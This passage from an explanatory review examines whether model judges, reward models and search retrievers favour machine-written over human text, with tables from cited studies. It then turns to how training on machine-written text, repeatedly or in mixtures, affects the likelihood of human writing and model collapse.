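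*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) did this with short fiction. It compared 100 stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum with 100 stories by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote 20 each. A group of 115 people and one model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without being told who or what had written them. The table gives average scores for six of the qualities.

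| Quality | People, human stories | People, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People's ratings of the two groups differed reliably on only two of the eleven qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and favoured the machine stories on both. The judge, Llama, scored the machine stories higher on all eleven and gave every one of them the maximum score on six, including originality and overall creativity. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so machine preference is a better description.

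Statistical significance exaggerates the difference between the judge and people on some qualities. For overall creativity, the judge's gap was 0.10 points and people's was 0.11, but only the judge's was significant, because its scores hardly varied. The judge's gap was still larger on nine of the eleven qualities, including novelty, where it was 0.70 points and people's was 0.15. The judge might have favoured the machine stories even more if the scale had gone above 5.

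The human ratings are also a rough standard. Each story received only about two ratings, and the human and machine stories answered different prompts. Participants, most of them native Italian speakers, could read the stories in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote some of the machine stories, had translated the human ones into Italian, and its translations may have removed some differences that readers would otherwise have noticed.

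In the same study, the judge gave stories with higher perplexity lower scores on all eleven qualities. People did much the same, but the relationship was weak, with correlations no stronger than −0.23. A judge that marks down unpredictable stories is therefore biased only if it does so more than readers would. The judge's correlations do not establish whether it does, because they cover human and machine stories together and may partly reflect who wrote each one.

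Model judges do not always prefer machine-written text. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same trivial story in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage, and 556 people and 13 models chose the version that better matched the intended style. Without authorship labels, the models showed no preference for machine text, choosing GPT-4's version 49.4 per cent of the time, while people slightly preferred it, choosing it 55.3 per cent of the time.

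Queneau's text may have been competitive with the machine-written text because he was a gifted stylist. The judges also had to apply a specific standard rather than pick the text they preferred. Familiarity could also have helped, because the models may have been trained on the book or discussions of it. They would then assign his text a much higher probability than most human writing.

### Labels that favour people

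In their main experiment, Haverals and Martin showed some judges the correct author of each version, Queneau or GPT-4, and showed other judges the two names swapped.

| Labels | Models choosing GPT-4's text | People choosing GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Correct | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Reversed | 64.1% | 61.5% |

Reversing the labels increased how often models chose GPT-4's text by 34.3 points, and how often people did by 13.7. All 13 models favoured text labelled as human, each more strongly than people did on average. The plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect, so Queneau's fame was not the main reason. In a second experiment, where 14 models each wrote versions of the passages and judged all the versions, reversing the labels made a difference of 25.8 points.

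The labels affected the models' choices even when one text broke a rule that could be checked. One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contains nine of them. The models chose this attempt in 29 per cent of trials when the label was correct and in 64 per cent when it named Queneau as the author. People were less likely to choose it under the false label. Haverals and Martin also examined pairs of explanations by the same model for the same two texts. In about a third of cases, the model had changed its choice after the labels were reversed.

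This result is compatible with the finding by Chae and colleagues that judges gave higher scores to work labeled as their own. That experiment compared a judge's "own" work with another model's, whereas this one compared a person's with a model's, so a judge could rank people first, itself second and other models last. In both experiments, changing the stated author changed the verdict on an identical text.

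Developers who compare human and machine answers can get different results depending on whether they tell the judge who wrote each one. Hiding the author's identity removes the effect of the label but not any bias towards machine style. Revealing it may help the human answer for reasons unrelated to quality.

Model judges' preference for text labelled as human-written also complicates the idea that they favour machine text because they recognise it. If they recognised machine authorship from style and reacted as they do to a label, they would rate machine text lower, but they rated it higher in the experiments with product descriptions and short stories. Judges may respond to features of machine writing without inferring who wrote it, or they may infer this but give it less weight than an explicit label.

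## Do reward models and search systems rank human writing too low?

Developers build a reward model from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, then training the result on preference pairs. They build many search systems in much the same way. Neither score includes a likelihood term, so a penalty for unlikely writing could come only from the starting model or the training examples.

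### Two sources of a learned taste

When models wrote both answers in every preference pair, the training data don't determine where human answers should rank. Training adjusts only the difference between the two scores in a pair, so a human answer's score depends on how patterns learned from machine answers happen to extend to it. Suppose labellers slightly favour polished answers, and the reward model learns to add 0.4 to the score for each point of polish on a ten-point scale. If all the machine answers have a polish between 7 and 9, polish alone implies that at most 69 per cent of labellers would prefer the more polished answer in a pair. An equally correct human answer with a polish of 3 scores 2 points less than a machine answer with a polish of 8, which implies that only 12 per cent of labellers would prefer the human answer. No labeller compared two such answers, so the data can't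 show whether the true figure is 12 per cent or, say, 50.

A reward model's scores also depend on the pretrained model it was built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked 54 short questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and recorded how each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever.

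The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models gave these words before any reward training. They then turned two of these models into reward models, using the same settings and 77,000 preference pairs. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for about a third of the training, and then stayed roughly constant. With another collection, about 100,000 pairs removed most of the difference. But a Qwen reward model still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs, and two published reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000. The method used to train those two is designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, and it may also have preserved the model's biases.

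These one-word answers about values show that a reward model can keep some of the starting model's leanings even after training on tens of thousands of preference pairs. Because the answers are so short, they don't show how a reward model would treat a human essay. They also don't show that a reward model computes likelihood, since a word's probability and its reward could both depend on the same internal associations.

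*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar inheritance in full answers. The team had eight models answer 977 prompts and scored the answers with reward models built on Qwen, Llama and Tulu 3, an open assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. Because reward models use different scales, the team converted the scores for each prompt into ranks. It then compared how different reward models ranked the same model's answers, so that differences in quality between the answering models would not be mistaken for bias.

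Reward models ranked answers from their own starting model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. This difference was statistically significant, and it remained when the team compared only reward models trained on the same preference data. The preference data also affected the rankings. Tulu's preference data includes answers by a Tulu model, and reward models trained on that data ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on another collection did.

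This test also used only model-written answers. Like self-preference in a judge, the bias puts a human answer at a disadvantage only against answers from the favoured family. But developers have a reason to keep a reward model and the model it trains in one family. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a Tulu model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Nine reasonably accurate reward models from Tulu's own line raised the average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4, although they were more accurate on the team's benchmark. Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same base model, so differences in post-training alone were enough to cause the mismatch.

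### Isolating one model's style

A text can have low perplexity under a model because it is easy for any model to predict or because it resembles that model's own writing. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, separated these possibilities by comparing each model with a panel of others:

predictability of an answer under model m = ln p(answer | prompt) under m ÷ number of bytes in the answer

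relative predictability = predictability under m − median predictability under the other models

If an answer has a surprise of 0.50 nats per byte under one model and a median of 0.60 under the others, its relative predictability for the first model is +0.10. A cliché with a surprise of 0.20 under every model gets zero.

The team applied this measure to 4,800 answers by 24 language models, using ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families as the panel, and then correlated relative predictability with the scores from five reward models. The table gives the rank correlations for half of the panel. Three of the reward models are from the Skywork series, AllenAI's is built on Llama 3.1 8B, and OpenAssistant's is older and built on DeBERTa.

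| Panel model | AllenAI | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Qwen 8B | Skywork Qwen 0.6B | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |

Across all ten panel models, the correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. Based on the squared correlations, a model's style is associated with about 1 per cent of the variation in reward ranks on average, and with 14 per cent for the largest correlation in the table.

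The model a reward model was built on explains little of this pattern. Skywork Qwen 8B was built on Qwen3 8B, yet its scores correlate less strongly with that model's style than with Llama 3.1 8B's. All five reward models favoured text that was relatively predictable under Qwen2.5 7B. OpenAssistant's reward model dates from 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed, so it cannot have learned the style from Qwen2.5's answers. The correlations don't control for quality, and answers that are relatively likely under Qwen2.5 may be better, so some of what Fein and colleagues describe as contamination by style may be legitimate.

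The panel comparison also cancels out any unlikelihood that all ten models share, which is the property that matters most for human demonstrations. If human writing is equally unlikely under all ten models, its relative predictability is zero for each of them, as it is for the cliché. The study can therefore detect a preference for one model's dialect over another's, but not a penalty for being unlikely under language models in general.

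### Why a simple correction may not work

Fein and colleagues were able to reduce several other biases by editing the list of numbers that a reward model computes just before its final score. For length, they took the average list for long correct answers and subtracted the average for short correct ones. Scaled to a length of 1, the difference is a direction *p*, and the correction removes whatever part of a new answer's list *h* lies along it:

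corrected h = h − (p · h) p

AllenAI's reward model scored a correct maths answer above an incorrect one 81.2 per cent of the time when the correct answer was concise, but 56.2 per cent of the time when it was verbose. After the correction, the figures were 81.9 per cent for concise answers and 75.5 per cent for verbose ones.

The researchers argue that no such correction can work for model style, because style is hard to separate from content and varies with the prompt. As evidence, they trained linear classifiers on the reward models' internal numbers. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other, where 0.5 is guessing. Scores were between 0.84 and 1.00 for length but between 0.66 and 0.85 for style, so a single direction in those numbers captures only part of the difference in style.

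This is weaker evidence than it may seem. After the researchers removed one direction, the figure for style dropped to between 0.53 and 0.62, as close to guessing as the figures for length (0.51 to 0.77). Linear correction may well fail for style, but the researchers didn't test this by applying the correction and measuring the resulting rewards.

The same study found a bias against hedging, which may matter more for human answers than any model's dialect. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy in ranking it above an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Human text contains more modal verbs of doubt than machine text, so a reward model that penalises hedging could underrate human answers regardless of how likely their wording is. The correction removed nearly all of this penalty. Human answers may benefit from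 often being short, since the four newer reward models penalised verbose answers.

### Human stories against machine stories

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, tested reward models directly on human writing. Their benchmark has 1,133 items, each with a story premise, one story labelled best and three labelled worse, so picking at random would be right 25 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a judge, was the most accurate existing system, at 66.3 per cent. The best existing reward model, ArmoRM, reached 49.7 per cent, and four of the eight reward models tested did worse than chance.

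In 509 items, a person wrote the best story and models wrote the other three. In the remaining 624, models wrote all four. Existing systems were much less accurate on the items with a human story. The researchers also tested a widely used automatic method of scoring stories. It picked the labelled winner 94 per cent of the time when models wrote all the stories and 54 per cent of the time when a person wrote the winner. They conclude that reward models tend to favour machine-written stories.

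The strength of this evidence depends on how the stories were labeled. The human stories came from WritingPrompts, a collection from an online writing forum. The team assumed that each was better than the three machine stories and asked annotators only to confirm this. The team discarded the 91 of the original 600 items that annotators marked "unsure". Annotators had no way to record that a machine story was better.

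Readers who don't know who wrote each story may disagree with the assumption, since people in Tutone and colleagues' study rated forum stories and machine stories about equally. If the annotators knew which story was supposed to win, that could also have swayed them, as labels swayed readers in Haverals and Martin's experiment.

The labels for the machine-only items came from a different process, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Four language models scored the stories. When their rankings agreed well enough, as they did for 394 of the 624 items, annotators checked the combined ranking, and the team kept it if the annotators couldn't decide. High accuracy on these items therefore partly means agreeing with other models, while high accuracy on the human items means agreeing with an assumption about people. A reward model could do worse on the human items without underrating any story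 that readers actually prefer.

Length could matter too. The team told the models to write at least a set number of words but kept any human story of 100 words or more, so a reward model that favoured long stories would seem biased against human writing. The results do establish that existing reward models often rank forum stories below machine stories, and that annotators were willing to endorse the opposite ranking in 85 per cent of cases. A blind comparison in which readers could choose any of the four stories would show how often the reward models were wrong.

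### When "human" becomes the shortcut

Xia and colleagues also trained a reward model of their own. To teach it to value human writing, they tried pairing human stories with machine stories and labelling the human ones better. Training converged quickly, but the resulting model's accuracy on their benchmark was below 30 per cent. They blame the large differences in quality and surface features between the two kinds of story, which let the model tell them apart without learning what makes a story good.

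A general preference for human text can't be the whole explanation. A reward model that always recognised the human story and guessed on the other items would score about 59 per cent on this benchmark. One that scored below 30 per cent must have missed many of the human stories too. It may have learned features of its training stories, such as their formatting, that the test stories lacked.

To address this, the team made the two stories in each pair more alike. In one set of about 10,000 pairs, two models wrote from the same premise, but only one of them saw how a human author had continued the story. The researchers labelled that model's version as better. Since both stories are worded by models, the reward model has to rely on differences in content. This probably teaches it something about human plots but little about human wording.

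Another 30,000 pairs did compare human text with machine text. In each, a model rewrote part of a human story, such as its ending, and the original counted as better. The rewriting was limited, so the two versions still had much in common. About 6,000 more pairs compared two human stories by how many readers each had attracted, and most of the rest compared machine stories. The researchers checked the assumptions behind the continuation and rewriting pairs on only 20 examples each.

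A reward model built on Qwen3 8B and trained on all of these pairs reached 75.0 per cent accuracy and did better than existing models on the human stories. When the team replaced the rewriting pairs with ordinary machine pairs, accuracy fell to 69.9 per cent, a larger drop than from replacing either of the other two sets. Direct comparisons between human and model texts can therefore be useful if the two texts differ in few respects.

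The new reward model may have acquired the opposite bias. The kurtosis of sentence lengths, a measure of how much a story mixes very short and very long sentences with ordinary ones, was 12 per cent higher in the stories it chose than in those labelled best, and slightly higher still when it chose wrongly. Uneven sentence length is typical of human writing, so the model may have been treating it as a sign of quality.

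### Document search as a test of cause

None of these experiments varied likelihood while holding quality fixed. Research on document search comes closer, because a model can rewrite a document without changing what it is about. Like a reward model, a neural retriever is a language model trained further to produce scores. It turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and scores a document's relevance by comparing the lists. Several groups have found that retrievers score machine rewrites above the human originals, an effect known as source bias.

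Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, tested whether low perplexity causes this by having Llama 2 7B rewrite human documents at several temperatures. A model sticks more closely to its most probable tokens at lower temperatures, so the lower-temperature rewrites had lower perplexity when measured with BERT, an older language model. The retriever ANCE also scored them as more relevant. On each of three collections, the correlation between average perplexity and average relevance was below −0.8. Human annotators found that the rewrites differed little in quality.

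A strong correlation between averages shows that the pattern is regular, not that the effect is large. Temperature also changes more than perplexity, since it affects which words a model uses and how often it makes mistakes. To deal with small differences in meaning, Wang and colleagues turned to a method from economics called two-stage regression. They first predicted each document's perplexity from its source alone, human or machine, and then predicted relevance from that predicted perplexity. With only two sources, the estimate reduces to a ratio:

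effect of perplexity = difference in average relevance between the sources ÷ difference in average perplexity between them

If human documents average a perplexity of 30 and a relevance of 70, and machine rewrites average 20 and 71, the estimated effect is −0.1 points of relevance per unit of perplexity. The researchers estimated this effect for six retrievers on three collections. It was negative and statistically significant in 10 of the 18 combinations, and positive but not significant in two.

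The method is valid only if a document's source affects its relevance score through perplexity alone. If retrievers instead scored machine rewrites higher because the rewrites state the topic more explicitly, the differences in relevance and perplexity would be the same, and the regression would still attribute the whole effect to perplexity. The result shows how large perplexity's influence would have to be to explain source bias, but it can't rule out other explanations.

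The same problem affects the proposed remedy, which estimates the effect on a small sample and removes it from the scores of new documents. In the example, human documents have 10 units more perplexity, so a correction of 0.1 points per unit raises their scores by the 1 point they had lost. This would equalise the averages even if perplexity did not cause the bias. The correction could also reward bad writing, because garbled text has high perplexity too.

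Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to suspect that perplexity contributes to source bias. They show that, in a simplified model of a retriever, the weight changes from learning to judge relevance are positively correlated with those from learning to predict words. A retriever would then pick up a preference for predictable text as a side effect of getting better at search, even if people had written every document in its training set. This would also explain an earlier observation that more accurate retrievers tend to show more source bias.

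Two studies from 2026 attribute the bias to relevance training, in which a language model learns from queries matched with relevant documents. One of them finds that the retriever's own perplexity does not explain the bias. This tests familiarity more directly than using BERT's perplexity for every retriever. Wang and colleagues' theory also gives relevance training a role, so the remaining dispute is over whether that training makes the retriever sensitive to predictability itself or to other features, such as explicit wording, that predictable documents tend to share.

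What developers should change about a reward model that underrates human writing depends on the cause. If predictability itself raises the score, the model could underrate human answers even when its preference pairs are fair, and the penalty might grow as human writing becomes less likely under newer starting models. Developers would then have to correct the scores or choose a different starting model. If the penalty comes from features learned during training, better pairs could remove it even if human text remained just as unlikely. Xia and colleagues' results somewhat support the second explanation, because changing the pairs changed the rankings of reward models built on the same Qwen model. But their labels rest on an assumption about which stories are better, and they didn't measure whether the remaining errors followed perplexity.

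## Does training on machine-written text make human writing less likely?

One round of training on machine-written text can make human writing less or more likely, depending on where that text comes from. Many rounds can do far more damage, mainly when no human text is left in the training data.

### One round of fine-tuning

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, used Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 prompts with answers written by people. They fine-tuned two post-trained Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on different sets of answers to the same prompts. One set came from the model itself, another came in equal parts from four models of similar size, including the Llama model, and the third was Dolly's human answers. They kept about 1,500 human answers for testing.

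The human answers were already unlikely before any fine-tuning. Their median perplexity under the smaller Llama model was 7.0, compared with 2.6 for other models' answers and 1.3 for the model's own. The gap is wider because the human answers were much shorter, averaging 79 tokens against 243, and because the models sampled with settings that favour probable tokens. The next table gives the average perplexity of the held-out human answers after fine-tuning.

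| Answers used for fine-tuning | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| The model's own | 11.04 | 5.86 |
| Four models' | 6.88 | 4.42 |
| People's | 4.34 | 3.68 |

When each model trained on its own answers, human text became less likely under the 8-billion-parameter model, while its likelihood barely changed under the larger one. The larger model got worse at predicting human text, from 5.94 to 6.88, when it trained on the smaller Llama's answers. But training on machine-written answers from four models made human text more likely under both.

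The running example suggests how this could happen. Schaffelder and Gatt sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and kept only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 90 per cent. With those settings, a model that gives "start" a probability of 0.9, "begin" 0.08 and "open" 0.02 writes "start" every time, and training on its output pushes the probabilities of the other two words towards zero. If one of the four models always writes "begin" and the others always write "start", a quarter of the training data contains "begin". Its probability can then rise from 0.08 to 0.25, close to the 0.3 among people, but "open" still disappears.

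Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of variety from the other effects of mixing different models' styles. They also removed outliers before averaging, because the perplexities of a few human answers were extremely high, some above a billion. The averages therefore leave out the least likely human answers. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and may have limited how much the models changed.

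The same study used each fine-tuned model as a judge to compare pairs of summaries of 100 news articles, some written by people and some by models. In the table, self-preference is the judge's average preference for Llama's summaries minus its average preference for all others. Machine preference is its average preference for all models' summaries minus its average preference for the human ones. Zero means no preference, and the maximum is 1.

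| Answers used for fine-tuning | 8B, self | 8B, machine | 70B, self | 70B, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| The model's own | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Four models' | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| People's | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

Human answers reduced self-preference most. However, the smaller model chose summaries from every source almost exactly half the time, so it may have shown less bias only because it had become worse at judging and was guessing.

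These results fit the familiarity explanation poorly. Training the smaller model on its own answers made human text less likely under that model, yet its preference for machine text fell. Training the larger model on human answers cut its perplexity on human text by more than a third, yet it kept most of its preference for machine text. The comparison is loose because perplexity was measured on answers to questions and preference on news summaries.

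### Machine-written text in pre-training

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on web pages, machine-written text and mixtures of the two. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the machine-written text, some by rephrasing web pages and the rest by writing "textbooks" on topics taken from the web. The team measured the trained models' average surprise on 15 collections of English text, all compiled by 2020, when people wrote nearly everything online.

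With large amounts of data, models trained on one third machine-rephrased text and two thirds web pages reached a given level of surprise at human text 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Adding the rephrased text therefore made human text more likely. Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on web pages, and training on machine-written textbooks alone was clearly worse. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web pages after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds stayed behind.

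Rephrased text may help because it keeps what a person had to say. The baseline probably matters too. The web pages were unfiltered, and one of the two rephrasing prompts asked for clear English like Wikipedia's, which is closer to some test collections. A carefully filtered corpus would have been harder to beat. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared rephrased text with curated web pages in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* and found that structured formats such as tables, tutorials and maths problems still did better.

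An average over 15 test collections can hide worse results on unusual writing. The machine-written text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web pages, and the models gave low probability to words that were common in a test collection but rare in the training data, including some Danish and Turkish words. Kang and colleagues also studied only one round of training, so none of their models were trained on text from models that had been trained on machine-written text.

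### How repeated training loses rare writing

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports the founding experiment on repeated training and traces model collapse to three sources of error. The main one is sampling error, which occurs because any finite collection of text omits some of what its author could have written. The other two are limits on what a model can represent and training that fails to find the best fit.

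Sampling error removes rare phrases first. Suppose a phrase is one in 10,000 of the phrases a model produces, and the next model learns from a sample of 10,000. The phrase has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from that sample. If the next model copies the sample's frequencies exactly, it gives the missing phrase zero probability, and no later model can bring it back. After enough rounds, only one phrase remains. Real language models lose phrases more slowly because they give some probability to text they have never seen.

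Sampling error doesn't change a phrase's frequency on average, because the phrases that survive become more common. It still makes human text less likely, because a fall in probability adds more surprise than an equal rise removes. If a phrase's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.005 in one chain and rises from 0.01 to 0.015 in another, the average probability is still 0.01, but the average surprise increases from 4.61 to 4.75 nats.

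Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. The model then generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block in the training articles, and these continuations became the training data for the next model. When later training sets contained no original text, perplexity on the real articles rose by 20 to 28 points over nine generations. When each training set also contained a random tenth of the original data, the rise was small. These models trained for ten passes instead of five, so the human text may not account for the whole difference.

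The measured likelihood of human text fell in this experiment, but even the last generation of models predicted Wikipedia better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning. The team generated text with beam search, which probably made the damage worse. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing tokens at random, so the models dropped rare wording systematically and not just by chance.

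### Replacing human text or adding to it

New web pages do not delete old ones, so in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of model chain. In one, each model's output replaced the earlier data, and in the other, it was added to that data. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Each model generated as much text as the original dataset contained. The table gives the surprise per token on held-out original stories for the smallest model, which has 9 million parameters.

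| Training data | Sampled at temperature 1 | Sampled at temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories only | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Accumulated, fourth model | 1.74 | 1.75 |
| Replaced, fourth model | 2.39 | 5.82 |
| Replaced, tenth model | 2.91 | 9.85 |

Replacing the data did damage that accumulating it avoided. The quantity of data explains part of the difference, because a fourth model, trained on a replacement set as large as the accumulated one, reached 2.18. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" text was machine-written too, and the results don't directly show what happens to human writing.

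The researchers also proved a result for linear regression, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to the previous models' noisy predictions. If the first model has an error of *e*, the error of the *n*th model is

with replacement: e × n

with accumulation: e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds 1.65. After ten models, the error is 10*e* with replacement and 1.55*e* with accumulation. The tenth round supplies only a tenth of the accumulated data, so its random error is weighted by a tenth, which becomes a hundredth when squared. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) shows that such results hold with probability 1, not just on average.

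The proof assumes that each round adds fresh random noise, which tends to cancel out. A stylistic habit does not cancel, because every model in the chain may have it. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analyse that kind of error. In their version of linear regression, the machine-written examples follow a rule that differs from the true one by a fixed amount. With many more examples than features, the error is approximately

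error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *d* the number of features, σ² the noise, *p* the machine-written share and c² the average squared difference between the two rules. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. A model that cannot fit both rules learns a weighted average of them, which differs from the human rule by *p* times the difference between the rules. Squaring and averaging that error gives the second term, p²c².

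The best-known claim from this work is that a machine-written share of 1 per cent can be enough for collapse, meaning that additional data eventually stops helping. By the formula, the error floor is only c²/10,000 at that share, compared with c²/4 at 50 per cent. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that error grows without limit, so the two results are compatible.

In their language experiment, Dohmatob and colleagues mixed children's stories with imitations by a small GPT-2 model. Here too, a language model had written the original stories. Even moderate amounts of imitation slowed improvement, and they expect improvement to stop eventually. Their earlier paper, *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), predicts a range of such slowdowns as machine text enters the training data. By contrast, when Meta's pre-training results are extrapolated to unlimited data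 and model size, nearly all the mixtures give lower surprise than web pages alone, although a projection that far beyond 3 billion parameters is uncertain.

### Can the model tell the two kinds of text apart?

Strong model collapse occurs in the regression because nothing in an example indicates whether its answer follows the true rule or the machine's, so the model has to compromise between them. This need not hold for language models, since a document usually contains many clues to who or what wrote it.

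Suppose that a fraction *a* of the training documents are human and that a model learns the mixture perfectly. It must then give every human document *x* at least this probability:

p(x) under the model ≥ a × p(x) among people

The document's total surprise is therefore at most ln(1/a) higher than under a perfect model of human writing. This limit is 2.3 nats if a tenth of the documents are human and 4.6 nats if one in a hundred is. Spread over 500 tokens, 4.6 nats is less than 0.01 nats per token. Most of the extra surprise comes in the opening words, before there is enough text to tell that a human wrote it.

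Real models learn imperfectly, and they learn human writing less well if they see less of it. But a large share of machine text doesn't have to turn human documents into outliers. The TinyStories results at temperature 0.3 fit this account. Text sampled at that temperature is very repetitive. It ruined the models trained on nothing else but did no visible harm when a quarter of the data was original.

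A toy model illustrates the opposite case, in which a model cannot distinguish the sources at all. Say that people use a certain word with probability 0.01, and that every model writes it half as often as its own probabilities imply, perhaps because of its sampling settings. A fraction *a* of each training set is new human text, and the previous model wrote the rest. If each model matches its training data exactly, then

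next probability = 0.01a + (1 − a) × 0.5 × current probability

The probability stops changing when both sides are equal, at

0.01a / (1 − 0.5(1 − a))

| Human share of each training set | Probability the word settles at | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 0.0067 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 0.0018 | 6.3 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 8.5 |
| 0% | 0 | rises by 0.69 per generation |

With any steady supply of human text, the word becomes rarer but does not vanish, and its probability soon levels off. At a human share of 10 per cent, the probability is 0.0055 after one generation and 0.0020 after five, and later generations hardly change it. On these assumptions, the gap between human and machine writing would widen for a few generations and then stop widening.

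In this toy model, keeping the old human text is not enough to stop the word's probability from falling. Suppose data accumulate as in the TinyStories experiment, with one equal batch per model and no new human text. The human share shrinks every round, and the word's probability drops to 0.0035 for the tenth model and 0.0011 for the hundredth, eventually approaching zero. Accumulation limits random errors, but a habit the models share still grows stronger, though slowly.

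The halving is arbitrary, and real habits may weaken or reverse from one generation to the next. For instance, OpenAI's models changed style abruptly with GPT-5. If each generation overused different words, the losses would partly cancel.

### Chains with new human text, selection and several models

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained chains of 20 generations of models with a steady supply of new human text. The models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and trained on tweets, Reddit posts or Wikipedia paragraphs, and their output joined a growing pool of data. With tweets, quality and variety barely changed when a sixteenth of the added text was machine-written. Both fell further as that share rose to about half, and the decline levelled off at higher shares.

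The choice of human text mattered as much as the ratio. One Reddit collection lost both quality and variety, while the other lost little of either. Across 800 smaller collections, those with a more varied vocabulary tended to deteriorate more, so the most distinctive human writing may be the most vulnerable. When the researchers trained models on text from several websites at once, the properties of one site's text had little effect on what the models wrote for another, as one would expect if models can keep different kinds of writing separate.

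The study measured the models' output, not the likelihood of human text. Its quality scores came from a model judge, so they may understate the deterioration if that judge had the preference for machine text described earlier.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares model collapse to the way languages change as each generation learns from the last. In laboratory studies of this process, people learn an artificial language from the previous participant's output, and whatever is hard to learn or remember gradually disappears. Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama 2 and Mistral models on their own output for ten generations. Rare forms disappeared first, and regular word forms displaced irregular ones in English, German and Turkish.

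Not every measure declined from the start. The researchers measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The decline did not occur when another model kept only the 70 per cent of passages that best conveyed their content, as tested by tasks such as answering questions about them. Keeping a random 70 per cent did not prevent it. Selection can therefore preserve useful structure, but selecting for clear content won't necessarily preserve an odd phrase that a person would have used.

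Selection may speed up the loss of such phrases. *Success Can Still Fail* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Ferbach and colleagues that repeatedly selecting preferred outputs can concentrate a model's probability on them and reduce variety. Test scores would not show this loss of variety. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), Luo, Huang and colleagues have each model write new questions aimed at its weaknesses, choose those of medium difficulty and use a stronger model to check the answers. Qwen3 4B averaged 71.1 per cent on four reasoning tests before training, 71.9 after training on human data and 72.9 with this method. A Llama 3 model trained on ordinary machine-written data improved at skills it was already good at but got worse at some weak ones, including algebra. The study measured only accuracy, so human solutions could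 have become less likely while the scores rose.

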